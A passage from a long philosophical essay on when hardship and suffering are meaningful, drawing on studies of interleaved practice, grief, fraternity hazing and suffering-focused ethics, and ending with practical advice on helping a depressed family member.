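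Students who did mixed problems made more mistakes in their homework and thought they were learning less, but they did better on both tests. Because the groups swapped methods, the result can't be due to one group being better at physics. The mixed order also spread each topic over several assignments, which may account for some of the benefit. Samani and Pan analysed only students who handed in all the homework, about 83% of the class, so we don't know how the harder method affected those who fell behind.

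In this case, unwelcome difficulty did people good. But the difficulty was very mild, since the students had the same number of problems either way and could stop working. Most of them presumably weren't suffering at all, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people learn from severe suffering.

Difficulty doesn't always help, even in a classroom. Designers created the font Sans Forgetica, with slanted letters full of gaps, to make readers work harder and so remember more. *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect* reports that several studies found it no better for memory than ordinary fonts. According to *Does Memory Accessibility Affect How Much We Learn from Studying?*, multitasking makes studying harder and learning worse. *Contemporary pedagogy?* explains that a difficulty stops being desirable when the learner lacks the knowledge or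 skill to respond to it. Mixed problems probably work because, unlike a hard-to-read font, they make students practise choosing a method, which the test will also require.

Zohar and colleagues apply a similar distinction to AI. They argue that a washing machine removes tedious effort that teaches people very little, but a chatbot that supplies ready-made answers also removes the effort that helps people learn. They worry most about young people, who still have skills to develop. They are happy for experienced people to save time with AI, and think it would be cruel to deny an AI companion to an isolated 85-year-old widow.

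### Grief, which nobody chooses

People don't choose to lose someone they love, and they can't stop grieving at will. Yet many would not want to feel nothing. *Finding the Good in Grief* (Cholbi, 2017) quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who says that you would rather not have lost the person, but once you have, it seems better to be pained by the loss than indifferent to it.

Cholbi thinks the pain of grief is part of a valuable activity. When someone central to our lives dies, we have to work out who we are without them, and this can give us self-knowledge. He compares this pain to the pain he felt in his years as a runner. He took no pleasure in it and tried to relieve it afterwards, but he found painless runs unsatisfying because testing his body's limits was part of what he valued. He therefore rejects the idea that the pain of grief is merely something to endure for a benefit, like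 the pain of a vaccination. If it were, the best grief would be painless, and of two siblings equally close to their father, the one who felt less pain at his death would be better off, which Cholbi finds far from obvious.

The comparison with running is helpful, but self-knowledge seems too narrow a good. A man who learns nothing about himself from his grandmother's death may still be glad that he cried at her funeral. A simpler explanation is that grief is part of loving someone who has died. Cholbi accepts that some grief never leads to self-knowledge and calls its pains "uncompensated".

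Greenberg (2010) discusses a question from the critic Louis Menand: if your grief were going to lift in six months anyway, would you take a pill today that made you feel the way you would feel then? Greenberg, a philosopher, would take it without hesitation, but most of the people he has asked would rather not. Their answers deserve some weight, though presumably few of them were newly bereaved when he asked.

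A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog considers a more drastic drug that would permanently remove any tendency to grieve. Someone could consistently take Menand's pill because they have children to look after but refuse the permanent drug because they don't want to become unmoved by any death.

### Hazing, which people may choose

Unlike grief, hazing is often voluntary. Cimino and Thomas (2026), in *Are Hazing Rituals Fungible?*, define it roughly as the burdens of joining a group that seem excessive or irrelevant to what the group does. Push-ups make sense for a sports team but not for a social club. StopHazing's *Fraternity and Sorority Guide for Prevention* focuses instead on humiliation, abuse and danger, and calls these hazing "regardless of a person's willingness to participate". A student may agree to them for fear of losing new friends.

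*Study of fraternity hazing reveals little connection to group solidarity* (2022) describes how Cimino and Thomas studied an American fraternity to test defenders' claim that hazing brings a group together. They followed six groups of new members through inductions of about ten weeks, surveying each group five times on how harsh and how fun the induction was and on seven measures of solidarity. The new members grew closer over time, but this had much more to do with fun than with harshness. Mahapatra (2022), in *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities*, quotes Cimino as saying that harshness had small positive links with solidarity, but that the effect of fun "dwarfed" them.

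That study covered only one fraternity, and Cimino says other researchers need to repeat it. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* found evidence on the other side in a survey of 146 people who had gone through initiations at American fraternities and sororities. Those who found the ritual more important to who they were also felt more at one with the group (a correlation of 0.43) and were more willing to make sacrifices for it. But the survey asked how self-defining the ritual was, and a solemn ceremony without any pain might be just as self-defining.

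Cimino suggests that hazing might instead drive out less committed people. If so, the remaining members would be more devoted on average even if hazing had made nobody more devoted. Anyone who judged hazing by asking members would then make the same mistake as the people who showed Diagoras the shipwreck paintings.

Fraternity members seem to doubt that their ordeals have to be so unpleasant. Cimino and Thomas asked 92 members of another fraternity to imagine running an induction and to design replacements for ordeals such as paddling and ice baths. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, their average agreement that a replacement would work was between 4.6 and 4.9. It was between 4.4 and 4.5 if the replacement was much less unpleasant, but between 3.2 and 3.5 if it was much more unpleasant. These answers are close to neutral, and some members may have wanted to avoid endorsing hazing,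 but the answers hardly support the idea that a group needs harsh ordeals.

### Six cases

The table applies the six questions to typical versions of six hardships. "Yes" always counts in favour of the hardship, so "yes" under "Need" means nothing milder would produce the same good.

| Case | Choice | Limits | Exit | Abilities | Good | Need | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathon training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Meaningful |
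| Hard apprenticeship | At the start | Usually | At a cost | Depends on the hours | Yes | In part | Mixed |
| Chemotherapy | Accepted | Usually | Yes, with a risk | Usually | Yes | Often | Worth bearing if it is likely to help |
| Grief | No, but often endorsed | Usually | No | Usually | Yes | Disputed | Usually meaningful |
| Hazing | Often | Usually | In theory | Usually | Yes | No | Pointless |
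| Childhood poverty | No | Often not | No | Often not | Rarely | No | Pointless |

Counting the "yes" answers doesn't show whether a hardship is meaningful. People can't opt out of grief and only partly choose it, but it is usually meaningful because of its connection to love. Hazing is easier to leave and more freely chosen, yet it is still pointless because people can become friends without it.

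*Marathon training* gets six "yes" answers for the typical runner. "Need" is a "yes" because running a long way is the achievement itself, so reaching the finish line by easier means would not achieve the same thing. People could still disagree about a runner whose training takes up every weekend. The runner may find it deeply meaningful, while their partner bears part of the burden by looking after the children alone.

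The parts of a hard apprenticeship have to be judged separately. A trainee chef needs to cook the same dish many times and hear what is wrong with it, which is often unpleasant, but doesn't need to be screamed at. Reasonable people will disagree about long hours, since some skills take a lot of practice and a chef has to learn to work when tired. Comparing how well trainees cook after working different hours would be a fair way to settle it.

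Chemotherapy resembles Cholbi's vaccination because the suffering accompanies the benefit but doesn't produce it. Any nausea that doctors could easily have prevented is therefore pointless, even if the treatment saves the patient's life. The hardest disagreements come near the end of life. One patient may accept weeks of sickness for a small chance of seeing a grandchild born, while another with the same odds may prefer to go home, and both can be right because they value different things.

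Grief can stop being meaningful for a particular person. If a widow still can't eat or leave the house after several years, her grief has damaged the abilities she needs for everything else, and treating it would not be disloyal to her husband. People will disagree about when grief reaches that point, and those who would take Menand's pill may think it does so on the first day.

The verdict on hazing is the one most likely to change with new evidence. If better studies showed that shared pain created a loyalty that shared fun could not, soldiers might have a reason to accept some painful hazing. Members of a social club would have a much weaker reason, because they don't have to trust each other with their lives.

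*Childhood poverty* is the hardest case to defend as meaningful hardship. A child doesn't choose it and can't leave, and hunger or worry about eviction can make it harder to learn. Adults who grew up poor sometimes say it taught them to be careful with money and to help their neighbours, but children can learn both without going hungry. People may reasonably disagree about where poverty begins. A child who has enough food and a safe home, but whose family can't afford holidays, faces a limited hardship. Seery's finding that people with some past adversity do better than people with none is more relevant to that child than to a hungry one.

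### How the sorting goes wrong

Suppose a woman who grew up hungry founds a food bank and says that her childhood gave her life its purpose. Her work is meaningful, and she may be right about where it came from. But the food bank exists to spare other children the same hunger. If her hunger had been a good thing, she would have less reason to run it. Her work is therefore a good reason not to credit a harm with the value of what someone later made of it, though that is an easy mistake to make.

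People who came through a hardship can also impose it on others. The Ethics Centre reports that leaders who built their careers on 80-hour weeks may see flexible work as a lack of commitment. One senior leader recalled getting through a difficult period without "nearly the same help as there is today", and the Centre warns that such attitudes can make workplaces less generous with counselling and other support. *Under the radar* describes senior medical students who tried to teach novices solidarity by punishing the whole group when one novice misbehaved. Their aim seems to have been good, but they could have pursued it by setting tasks the novices had to do together.

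Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren, in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, found that people who have endured a hardship can be harsher than others towards someone who fails to endure it. Ricochet quotes their account of a study in which more than 200 people read about a man who couldn't find work and ended up selling drugs. People who had overcome unemployment judged him more severely than people who were unemployed at the time or had never been.

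That doesn't mean former sufferers are generally unkind. They may help strangers readily and still be hard on someone who couldn't do what they did. The Real Good Center points out that people who used to be poor often help design welfare programmes. It would be a mistake to leave them out, because they know things other designers don't, but it would be sensible to ask people who are poor now as well.

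The opposite mistake is to treat all discomfort as harm. If a physics teacher went by students' ratings, they would group the problems by topic and the students would learn less. In *The Other Side of Happiness*, Bastian (2018) argues more broadly that we need contrast to feel pleasure and that dulling pain can dull pleasure too. In two studies he describes, 167 students took either paracetamol or a placebo and then looked at pictures. Those who took the painkiller reacted less strongly to both the unpleasant and the pleasant pictures.

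The argument from contrast is a reason not to take painkillers for every small ache, but a very poor one for withholding morphine from a dying patient, whose pain leaves little room for pleasure. A cold swim may make a hot bath more enjoyable, but nobody needs two years of depression to get that kind of contrast. The argument is also limited because, as the Oxford post points out, nearly all adults have already suffered quite a lot and can remember it.

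### Whether only hindsight can tell

Cholbi says we may learn only afterwards whether a period of grief was valuable, and Janaway's account of growth implies something similar. If that is true of hardship in general, a test that people apply beforehand might seem useless.

But the test is about what people have reason to do, and a good decision can turn out badly. A runner who tears a tendon may still have trained sensibly, and driving drunk is reckless even when the driver gets home safely. If an ordeal leaves nine people out of ten worse off and one better off, the person who benefits may be sincerely grateful, but none of the ten had good reason beforehand to expect to be that person.

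We can also use other people's results to judge beforehand whether a hardship is likely to help. Nobody could be sure that mixed problems would help that physics class until the results came in, but the next teacher can read the study.

Some uncertainty will remain about which hardships are meaningful, especially those that change what people value. That makes it more important to set limits on hardship and to be able to leave. An apprentice who isn't sure that a harsh kitchen is teaching them anything can give it three months and then leave. The uncertainty also doesn't justify imposing hardship on others. If people can tell only in hindsight which hardships were meaningful, a manager who demands 80-hour weeks from new staff can't know that the hardship will be meaningful.

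## Weigh the goods that remain against severe suffering

Suppose Ruth's brother never goes to the doctor, stays depressed for two years, and comes out of it wiser. Knowing how often this happens wouldn't settle whether his wisdom was worth the misery. To judge that, we need a view about how much suffering matters compared with other things, and the survivorship-bias argument doesn't include one.

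Classical utilitarians, for example, add up everyone's happiness, subtract everyone's suffering, and prefer whatever gives the highest total. They need accurate figures, so they have as much reason as anyone to correct for missing witnesses. Suppose two years of untreated depression adds 100 units of suffering, and an insight gained from it brings 200 units of happiness. In the earlier example, 53% of the accounts reported a benefit. A utilitarian who took that for the true rate would expect 106 units of happiness and think the wait worthwhile. At the real rate of 10%, the expected happiness is only 20 units, so a utilitarian who knew that rate would want the brother treated.

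But suppose the insight brought 2,000 units, perhaps because it led to a book that delighted thousands of readers. The expected gain at the real rate would then be 200 units, so the same utilitarian would have to approve of the wait. Most people with suffering-focused views would still object, though for different reasons.

### Giving suffering extra weight

One option is to give a unit of suffering more weight than a unit of happiness. Knutsson quotes the philosophers Arrhenius and Bykvist, who wrote in 1995 that "disutility has greater weight than utility". With a weight of three, the brother's 100 units of suffering count as 300, and an expected gain of 200 is too small to outweigh them. A gain of 400 would be enough, so extra weight makes suffering harder to justify but never rules it out.

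The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Compensation Question* describes a comparison by Mayerfeld that supports this view. Hospitals can spend money on anaesthesia for surgical patients or, hypothetically, on a drug that gives already happy people pleasure as intense as the pain of surgery. Most of us would presumably choose the anaesthesia. But pleasure that intense is hard to imagine, so we may be comparing the pain of surgery with something more like a good holiday. Vinding points out that it isn't clear how to measure happiness and suffering on a common scale. If nobody can, neither a weight of three nor the utilitarian's weight of one has a clear meaning.

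### When one person suffers and another benefits

Suppose that 500 of the 2,000 units go to the brother and 1,500 to his readers. His own expected gain is then 50 units, half of what he loses. Derek Parfit thought it "clearly true" that benefits to people who are already well off can't compensate someone else for a burden, unless that person loves the people who benefit. Mayerfeld is also more confident that suffering matters more than happiness when the two fall to different people.

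In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a technician is trapped in a transmitter room during a World Cup broadcast. He is in agony and will be until the broadcast ends. If the station stopped it, millions of viewers would miss some excitement but feel no distress. Many people think the station should stop the broadcast, no matter how many viewers it has.

A classical utilitarian can agree that the viewers' excitement doesn't compensate the technician, who gets nothing from it, and still claim that it morally outweighs his pain. Parfit's principle rules out the trade only if we add that other people's happiness can never justify an uncompensated burden. That further claim seems too strong for small burdens. A town may hold a street festival even though the noise will annoy a few residents. Vinding disagrees, and doubts that we may impose even a pinprick on one person to please another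 if the pinprick makes the person who receives it feel bad overall.

Within a single life, whether a benefit can justify suffering depends largely on consent. The runner accepts a bad half-minute for a later benefit, and nobody else suffers for it. Vinding cites Seana Shiffrin's principle that we may harm someone without their consent to protect them from greater harm, but not to give them a pure benefit. A doctor may therefore break an unconscious patient's ribs to restart their heart, but nobody may make a man depressed to make him wise. Shiffrin's principle is about causing harm, so it doesn't directly cover people who fail to help. Vinding argues that the difference matters less than we tend to think, since suffering that others allow is just as bad for the victim as suffering they cause.

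If one untreated patient in ten gains an insight and the other nine gain nothing, we must again ask whether one person's gain can compensate for other people's suffering. A defender can fairly say that each patient took a gamble for their own sake only if the patients agreed to it.

### Suffering that its victim finds beyond compensation

On any of the views so far, a person's own later happiness could make up for any amount of suffering. Someone who gives extreme suffering lexical priority denies this, holding that no amount of a lesser thing can outweigh it. Vinding defends a version called the principle of sympathy for intense suffering. It gives the highest priority to preventing suffering when the sufferer finds it unbearable and judges, if only for that moment, that no good could outweigh it. Vinding also applies the principle to suffering of similar intensity in animals and people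 who can't make such judgements.

The argument for it begins with someone in agony, who may judge that nothing could make up for their agony, and someone in bliss, who may judge that their bliss makes up for anything. We usually trust people about their own experience, but these two judgements can't both be right. Vinding sides with the person in agony. Accepting the happy person's judgement would mean telling the sufferer that their agony was acceptable because someone else felt wonderful.

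Vinding relies mainly on the testimony of Dax Cowart, a pilot. In 1973, when Cowart was 25, a propane explosion killed his father and severely burned two thirds of Cowart's skin. Doctors treated him for 14 months although he kept asking them to let him die. He later earned a law degree, married and described his life as happy, but he still thought no happiness could make up for what he had been through.

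Cowart's testimony is no better evidence of how people usually judge their suffering than that of Jerry Long, the paralysed student who wrote to Frankl that his growth had required suffering. But the principle of sympathy depends only on there being some cases like Cowart's, and Cowart kept his view long after the worst pain had ended.

That persistence matters because critics say people in pain overrate how important pain is. Vinding discusses a comparison with eating potato chips. Someone in the middle of a bag may forget about their health, but nobody concludes that chips matter more than health. Vinding replies that chip eaters are often following a craving for something they barely enjoy, whereas a person in agony directly feels how bad it is. Comfortable people can misjudge pain too, as Kahneman's students did when they chose the longer cold-water trial.

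This reply is more convincing about how bad the pain is than about how it compares with everything else. A person in agony can hardly picture the next forty years, so they can't easily judge whether those years would be worth the pain. A woman in 1840 might have her leg amputated without anaesthetic, prefer death for the ten minutes it takes, and then live happily for forty years, glad that the surgeon didn't stop. Vinding's principle implies that those happy years can't outweigh the ten minutes, and that the operation was right only if it prevented other suffering at least as serious, which is hard to accept. Vinding applies the principle within lives as well as between them, but notes that someone could accept it only between people. This narrower version lets the woman decide whether the operation was worth it, and still rules out imposing such agony on her for other people's pleasure.

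Mayerfeld's view leaves more room for other values. He thinks suffering is bad in itself and that everyone has a duty to relieve it, but he treats this as one duty among others. On a pluralist view like this, a nurse has a very strong duty to find morphine for a dying patient, but may not kill another patient to get it, even painlessly. Mayerfeld also gives extreme suffering of a certain intensity and duration lexical priority over mild suffering. His claim that no number of stubbed toes is as bad as prolonged torture is easier to accept than the claim that no number of happy years could outweigh ten terrible minutes.

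### One person above the line, a million below it

If some suffering has lexical priority, there seems to be a line above which it does. Suppose we rate suffering from 1 to 100 and draw the line just above 90. A doctor can spare one person an hour at 91 or spare a million people an hour at 90. If we add up the ratings, the doctor can prevent either 91 units of suffering or 90 million. On a strict lexical view, the doctor should help the one person, even if there were a billion people at 90.

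The essay *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* calls this a kind of mugging. A criminal who threatened to push one person's suffering past the threshold could make someone who holds the view inflict slightly milder torment on any number of people.

Philosophers also use a longer sequence to argue against drawing any line. One person suffering for an hour at 100 seems less bad than ten people suffering for an hour at 99. Ten people at 99 seem less bad than a hundred at 98, and so on. After 99 such steps, we conclude that one person's hour at 100 is less bad than an hour of the mildest discomfort for 10⁹⁹ people. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject at least one step, which means treating two very similar levels of suffering as enormously different in importance.

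One way to make the threshold less sharp is to let many smaller sufferings add up to it. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* objects that a tiny amount of added suffering could then matter more than any amount of joy. Poking someone with a paper clip in exchange for ice cream might be fine in one world but forbidden in another, because a leg broken there 10,000 years ago had already brought the total closer to the threshold.

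Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, uses a result by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz to give a better reply. Suppose that enough stubbed toes could be worse than one or two seconds of torture, but that no number of them could be as bad as three seconds. In a sequence that runs from one stubbed toe to one, two and then three seconds of torture, enough repetitions of each item are still worse than the next one.

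To see how that could work, let each second of torture count as 1 unit of badness, and let *n* stubbed toes together count as

2.5 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

On this formula, 51 stubbed toes are worse than one second of torture, and 161 are worse than two. But the total for stubbed toes never reaches 2.5 units, so it can't match three seconds of torture. A view like this could imply both that the doctor should help the million people at 90 and that no number of stubbed toes is as bad as prolonged torture.

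The drawback is that later toes hardly count. The thousandth adds about 1/23,000 as much badness as the first, although it hurts just as much. In *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, Vinding (2022) suggests that each toe could add the same amount when we compare toes with toes, and less only when we compare them with something much worse. This is a little artificial, but so is assuming that a million small pains add up to one great one.

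Vinding prefers to say that lexical priority comes in degrees. It might be true only to degree 0.01 that suffering at one level is lexically worse than suffering one step below. If the degrees simply add up, the claim is fully true of levels a hundred steps apart. Justin Klocksiem instead keeps a sharp threshold between discomfort and genuine pain, which he thinks feel different in kind. A commenter on the essay about muggings similarly says that suffering just below the extreme might feel extremely different from extreme suffering. That may be true, but the critic can raise the same objection about any two levels that do feel almost the same.

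One can also reply that, in practice, suffering fluctuates. If one in 10,000 of the million people crossed the line for a moment during the hour, the doctor would be choosing between one person in extreme suffering and a hundred. Even a strict lexical view could then favour the million. Vinding gives this kind of answer for real cases, but accepts in theory that a split second of unbearable suffering is worse than any duration of bearable suffering.

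Views without thresholds also have difficulties. Thornley (2021) argues in *A dilemma for lexical and Archimedean views in population axiology* that when we rank populations by how good their lives are, views with and without lexical priority face similar dilemmas.

The case of the million is a strong objection to a sharp line, but it doesn't support the view that suffering is redemptive. It compares suffering with other suffering, so a person could accept the objection and still deny that any insight is worth an hour at 91.

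### An argument from milder premises

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that people who would never start with a lexical view may have to accept one. The argument is about whole lives and has two main premises:

- Some number of lives of torture, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- Any number of happy lives can be outweighed by enough lives that are not worth living, even if they are only just below that level.

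Many people find both plausible. Mogensen also assumes that we can always rank two populations, that these rankings are consistent, and that adding the same people to both populations never changes their ranking.

Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than 1,000 lives just below the point where life is worth living. Two tortured lives would then be no worse than 2,000 such lives, and ten billion would be no worse than ten trillion. That contradicts the first premise, and replacing 1,000 with any other number leads to the same problem. So one tortured life must be worse than any number of lives just below that point.

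If we add a million happy lives, the second premise implies that some number of lives just below the level, say a billion, outweighs them. One tortured life is worse than that billion, so it also outweighs the million happy lives. The same reasoning works for any number of happy lives, however happy they are.

Mogensen doesn't conclude that we should accept this. Its biggest problem is that it seems to make human extinction desirable, since a long future will almost certainly contain some tortured lives. A defender could reply that the threshold might be so extreme that no life ever crosses it, or that a ranking of outcomes doesn't settle what anyone ought to do.

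The other option is to reject a premise. We might accept that enough lives just below the level would be worse than ten billion lives of torture, or hold that some lives are good enough to justify any number of lives just below the level. Denying that we can always rank two populations doesn't help much, because the remaining premises still imply that some number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness.

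Mogensen also questions the most famous support for lexical views, Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child in a cellar. Mogensen thinks we object mainly because the citizens use the child. If the child lived far away, and helping would destroy the city only as a side effect, Mogensen would no longer feel sure that the citizens should help. Mayerfeld considered a similar case and said his objection remained.

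Vinding offers a way to separate the two explanations. Torturing one person to save a crowd from worse torture also uses that person, but most people find it less objectionable than torturing someone to entertain the crowd. This suggests that being used isn't the whole problem, and that it matters whether the benefit is relief or pleasure. It leaves open whether some amount of pleasure could justify the torture.

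Mogensen's argument is about whole lives, so it covers fewer cases of severe suffering than it might seem to. Someone who had seventy good years and then died in agony, for example, probably didn't have a tortured life in Mogensen's sense.

### Whether suffering matters less than we think

In *How Much Does Suffering Matter?*, the psychiatrist Kious (2025) challenges the assumption behind all these views that suffering is very important in itself. Kious focuses on distress about a threat to something a person values, such as fear of dying or grief for a child. On Kious's "indicator theory", this distress is mainly a sign that something else matters. On this view, a doctor should treat cancer because of what it does to the patient's life, and the patient's anxiety adds nothing to that reason.

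In Kious's main example, two men arrive at a hospital with equally serious heart attacks, and there is equipment to treat only one at a time. One man is terrified, though his terror won't affect his chances, while the other is calm after years of meditation. Kious thinks the doctor should flip a coin, because the calm man could fairly complain if he lost his turn for being less afraid. Counting both the danger and the fear of it would be "double-counting", and would favour whoever gets most upset.

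The coin flip seems right, but fairness could explain why. When two lives are at stake, a difference in fear may be too small to justify denying someone an equal chance. It could still matter a lot when less is at stake. Kious considers two soldiers with injured toes. Without treatment, one will lose ten millimetres of toe, while the other will lose only five but is at high risk of long-term anxiety. Neither loss would affect how they walk. Kious thinks the first soldier clearly has the stronger claim, though many people would gladly give up five millimetres of toe to avoid years of anxiety.

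Kious accepts that distress has some weight of its own, since it would be wrong to terrify a stranger with a secret device even if nothing else in his life changed. Kious also agrees that severe, lasting anxiety could give a patient a stronger claim, but thinks this is mostly because the anxiety interferes with the rest of life. The theory doesn't directly cover bodily pain, and someone who thinks agony is terrible simply because of how it feels will wonder why despair should be so different.

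Even if Kious is right, the theory doesn't support the claim that distress is good for people. It implies that we should deal with the loss or danger behind the distress, usually quickly.

Another challenge concerns our intuitions about pleasure and pain. A fatal injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single mating increases it, so natural selection may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. According to this objection, if we could feel pleasures as strong as our worst pains, we might see that the two matter equally. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* discusses a version of this argument that it traces to an essay by Shulman.

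The reply is that evolution may also have biased us the other way. Animals that strive to stay alive leave more offspring, so we may be inclined to believe that existence is worth almost any amount of suffering. And some people who have experienced unusually intense bliss still deny that it can outweigh suffering, though they are few and may be unusual in other ways. Nobody can say which bias is stronger, so the objection is a good reason to be less certain that equally intense happiness and suffering differ in importance.

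If evolution made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, a classical utilitarian will still count those pains as more intense, because they are. This evolutionary explanation is not a reason to think that actual pain is less bad than it feels. The pleasures that might balance our worst pains are not available to anyone who is ill today.

### What the views imply for the three cases

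| View | Runner | Two years of untreated depression | Dying without morphine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Fine if the benefits are greater | Acceptable only if the expected gains are greater, counting gains to others | Acceptable only if others gain enough |
| Extra weight for suffering | Usually fine | Needs much larger gains | Needs enormous gains |
| No compensation across people | Fine, since the runner benefits | Only the patient's own gains count | Lessons for the family don't count |
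| Lexical priority for extreme suffering | Below the line | Depends on whether it becomes extreme | Happiness can't outweigh the worst hours |
| Principle of sympathy | Doesn't apply | Applies to moments the patient finds unbearable and beyond compensation | Probably applies for hours at a time |
| Mayerfeld's pluralism | No need to interfere | Strong duty to help, weighed with other duties | One of the strongest duties to help |
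| Indicator theory | Doesn't cover physical pain | Treat it mainly for what it takes from the person's life | Fear adds little, and the theory doesn't cover the pain |

None of these views gives anyone a reason to stop the runner. They also agree that the patient without morphine should get it, since the pain does so little good and the drug is so cheap. A classical utilitarian could approve of the pain if enough other people benefited, but nobody has identified a benefit nearly that large.

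The depressed person's case is less settled. On the evidence so far, nearly all the views favour treatment if it is available, because the expected gains from waiting are small and the losses are large. The views can conflict when money is short. Suppose a clinic can afford either morphine for one dying patient or treatment for a thousand people with long depressions. A classical utilitarian would probably treat the thousand, and so might someone who gives suffering extra weight, since the depressed people are suffering too. A strict lexical view favours the dying patient if none of the thousand ever reaches extreme suffering. But in a group that large, some almost certainly will, and the clinic would have to estimate how many and for how long.

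## Act on the judgement when you care about the person

Many more people have a brother who won't get out of bed, a pupil in tears over homework, or a seat on the committee that orders a hospital's drugs than will ever run a clinic that has to choose between one dying patient and a thousand depressed ones. They can all ask much the same questions in the same order, starting with the suffering that is worst and hardest to undo.

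### The order of choices

Relieving severe, unwanted suffering comes first. A doctor whose patient is in agony should treat the pain before discussing what the illness might mean, and a government whose hospitals have no morphine should buy some. Ruth can't prescribe anything for her depressed brother, but she can find a doctor, call the office and drive him there. If he talks about killing himself, she should treat it as an emergency, stay with him and get professional help at once.

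People who have chosen a hardship usually need a different kind of help. A friend who worries about a runner's burning legs could cycle alongside with water or insist that a doctor look at a sore foot, but shouldn't hide the running shoes. A parent whose daughter is struggling with the violin can find her a good teacher and let her keep practising.

It is often hard to tell what would help someone else, so the next step is to ask. A pupil who is stuck may want a hint, an easier problem or ten more minutes. Ruth's brother may want company on the way to the doctor more than another argument for going. The answer can also change, as when a cancer patient wants less morphine on the day his children visit.

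Nobody should make another person suffer, or leave them suffering, in the hope that they will grow. If a father delays treatment for his son's broken arm to teach him not to climb trees, the boy spends more hours in pain for a lesson he has already learned from the fall. People also shouldn't offer meaning in place of relief. A chaplain may greatly comfort a dying patient, but the hospital should still provide morphine for the pain.

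When people find meaning in their own suffering, we can support them. Vinding points out that believing one's pain is useful can make it much easier to bear, and that a sense of purpose can prevent despair. If Ruth's brother says his illness brought the two of them closer, she can be glad with him. But Vinding warns against treating the relief that meaning brings as a reason to allow more suffering.

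### Deciding without knowing who would benefit

Ruth's brother might be one of the few people who gain something valuable from a longer depression, but nobody can tell in advance. One way to decide is to treat him as one of many people in the same position.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people are ill and each will suffer 20 units more without relief than with it, and that 5% of them, or 50 people, would each gain a good worth 10 units from the extra suffering. Withholding relief adds 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 units of suffering and produces 50 × 10 = 500 units of good, so it does forty times as much harm as good.

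A defender could fairly object that wisdom is worth more than 10 units. For the gains to equal the suffering, the 50 people would have to gain 20,000 units in total, or 400 each, which is enough to make up for twenty such periods of suffering. If wisdom is worth only 10 units, no success rate is high enough, because even if all 1,000 people gained it, the total would be 10,000.

The break-even point depends on the assumptions:

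| What changes | Harm of withholding relief | People who gain because of it | Good each must gain to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20,000 | 50 | 400 |
| Half of the 1,000 would gain | 20,000 | 500 | 40 |
| Relief has side effects worth 5 units each | 15,000 | 50 | 300 |
| 30 of the 50 would gain the good even with relief | 20,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Relief works for only half the people | 10,000 | 25 | 400 |
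| Suffering counts three times as much | 60,000 | 50 | 1,200 |

Less effective relief doesn't change the answer, because the people it wouldn't help will suffer, and perhaps learn from it, whatever anyone decides. They don't affect the comparison, as long as the people who would gain are spread evenly.

At the break-even point, 950 people each lose 20 units and 50 people each end up 380 units ahead, so anyone who denies that one person's gain can make up for another's loss will still favour relief.

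### What relief can close off

Relief also usually keeps options open, which the sum leaves out. A person who has recovered can still think about what happened, and can choose hardship such as fasting or mountaineering if they want it, but someone who has been depressed for two extra years can't get those years back. If Ruth persuades her brother to try a treatment he doesn't need, he may lose some time and have side effects, but if she persuades him to wait when he does need treatment, he could lose his job or his life.

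Vinding warns against assuming that we know how to relieve suffering just because it is urgent, and concludes that learning what works is urgent too. For Ruth, this is a reason to get her brother an appointment soon rather than give him a friend's leftover pills.

Some ways of relieving suffering also close off options. Heavy sedation near the end of life can take away a patient's last chance to talk to his family, and some operations for chronic pain permanently damage nerves. Opioids can lead to dependence. Dropping out of a degree may end a student's misery within a day, but the university may not take her back. It makes sense to try something reversible first, such as a lower dose or a term's leave, if it would relieve enough of the suffering. If nothing reversible would help enough, a patient may reasonably choose the irreversible option, preferably after discussing it while he can still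 think clearly.

### When the person says no

Suppose Ruth's brother refuses to see a doctor. She can ask again next week, find out what puts him off and offer to sit in the waiting room, but in general the decision is his. He knows his own life better than she does, and being overruled is distressing in itself. If she tricks him into going, he may not trust her the next time he needs help.

An exception is when someone is in immediate danger or can't understand the choice. Other people may then have to step in, using as little force as they can and giving the choice back as soon as possible. Depression makes this difficult because "nothing will help" may be a symptom of the illness. But disagreeing with the doctor shouldn't be enough to show that a patient can't decide, or no depressed patient could ever refuse anything. It is fairer to ask whether the patient understands what the doctor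 is offering and what may happen without it.

Critics worry that people who give priority to suffering will ignore such refusals. Vinding replies that one can hold a suffering-focused view and still value freedom for its own sake, and that anyone trying to reduce suffering needs the trust that comes from respecting it. He does rank extreme suffering above freedom when the two conflict. He thinks it would be wrong, for example, to give more freedom to people on one planet, who don't suffer from the lack of it, if that meant adding extreme suffering on another. That seems right, but the example sets one group's freedom against another group's suffering, so a person could agree with it and still refuse to force relief on a patient who doesn't want it.

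Even accurate predictions don't always justify overruling someone. Dax Cowart became happy again after the treatment he had refused, but he still didn't think the happiness made up for the treatment.

People who care about the same person may also disagree. Ruth's mother might believe that suffering brings people closer to God and still want her son to eat and sleep. Vinding recommends looking for aims that both sides share. In his example, a Republican and a Democrat who each planned to give $1,000 to their own party agree to give the money to a charity they both like instead. The charity gets $2,000, and neither party gains an advantage. Similarly, Ruth and her mother can make the appointment without resolving their disagreement about theology.

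However, Vinding notes that some of the bitterest disputes are between allies who share an aim but disagree about facts or strategy. Two sisters who both want their brother to recover could fall out over whether he needs medication or therapy. Vinding suggests that each should treat the other's opinion as some evidence and move towards it, then compromise on whatever disagreement is left. The sisters might also ask the doctor and their brother.

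### Difficulty that people want to keep

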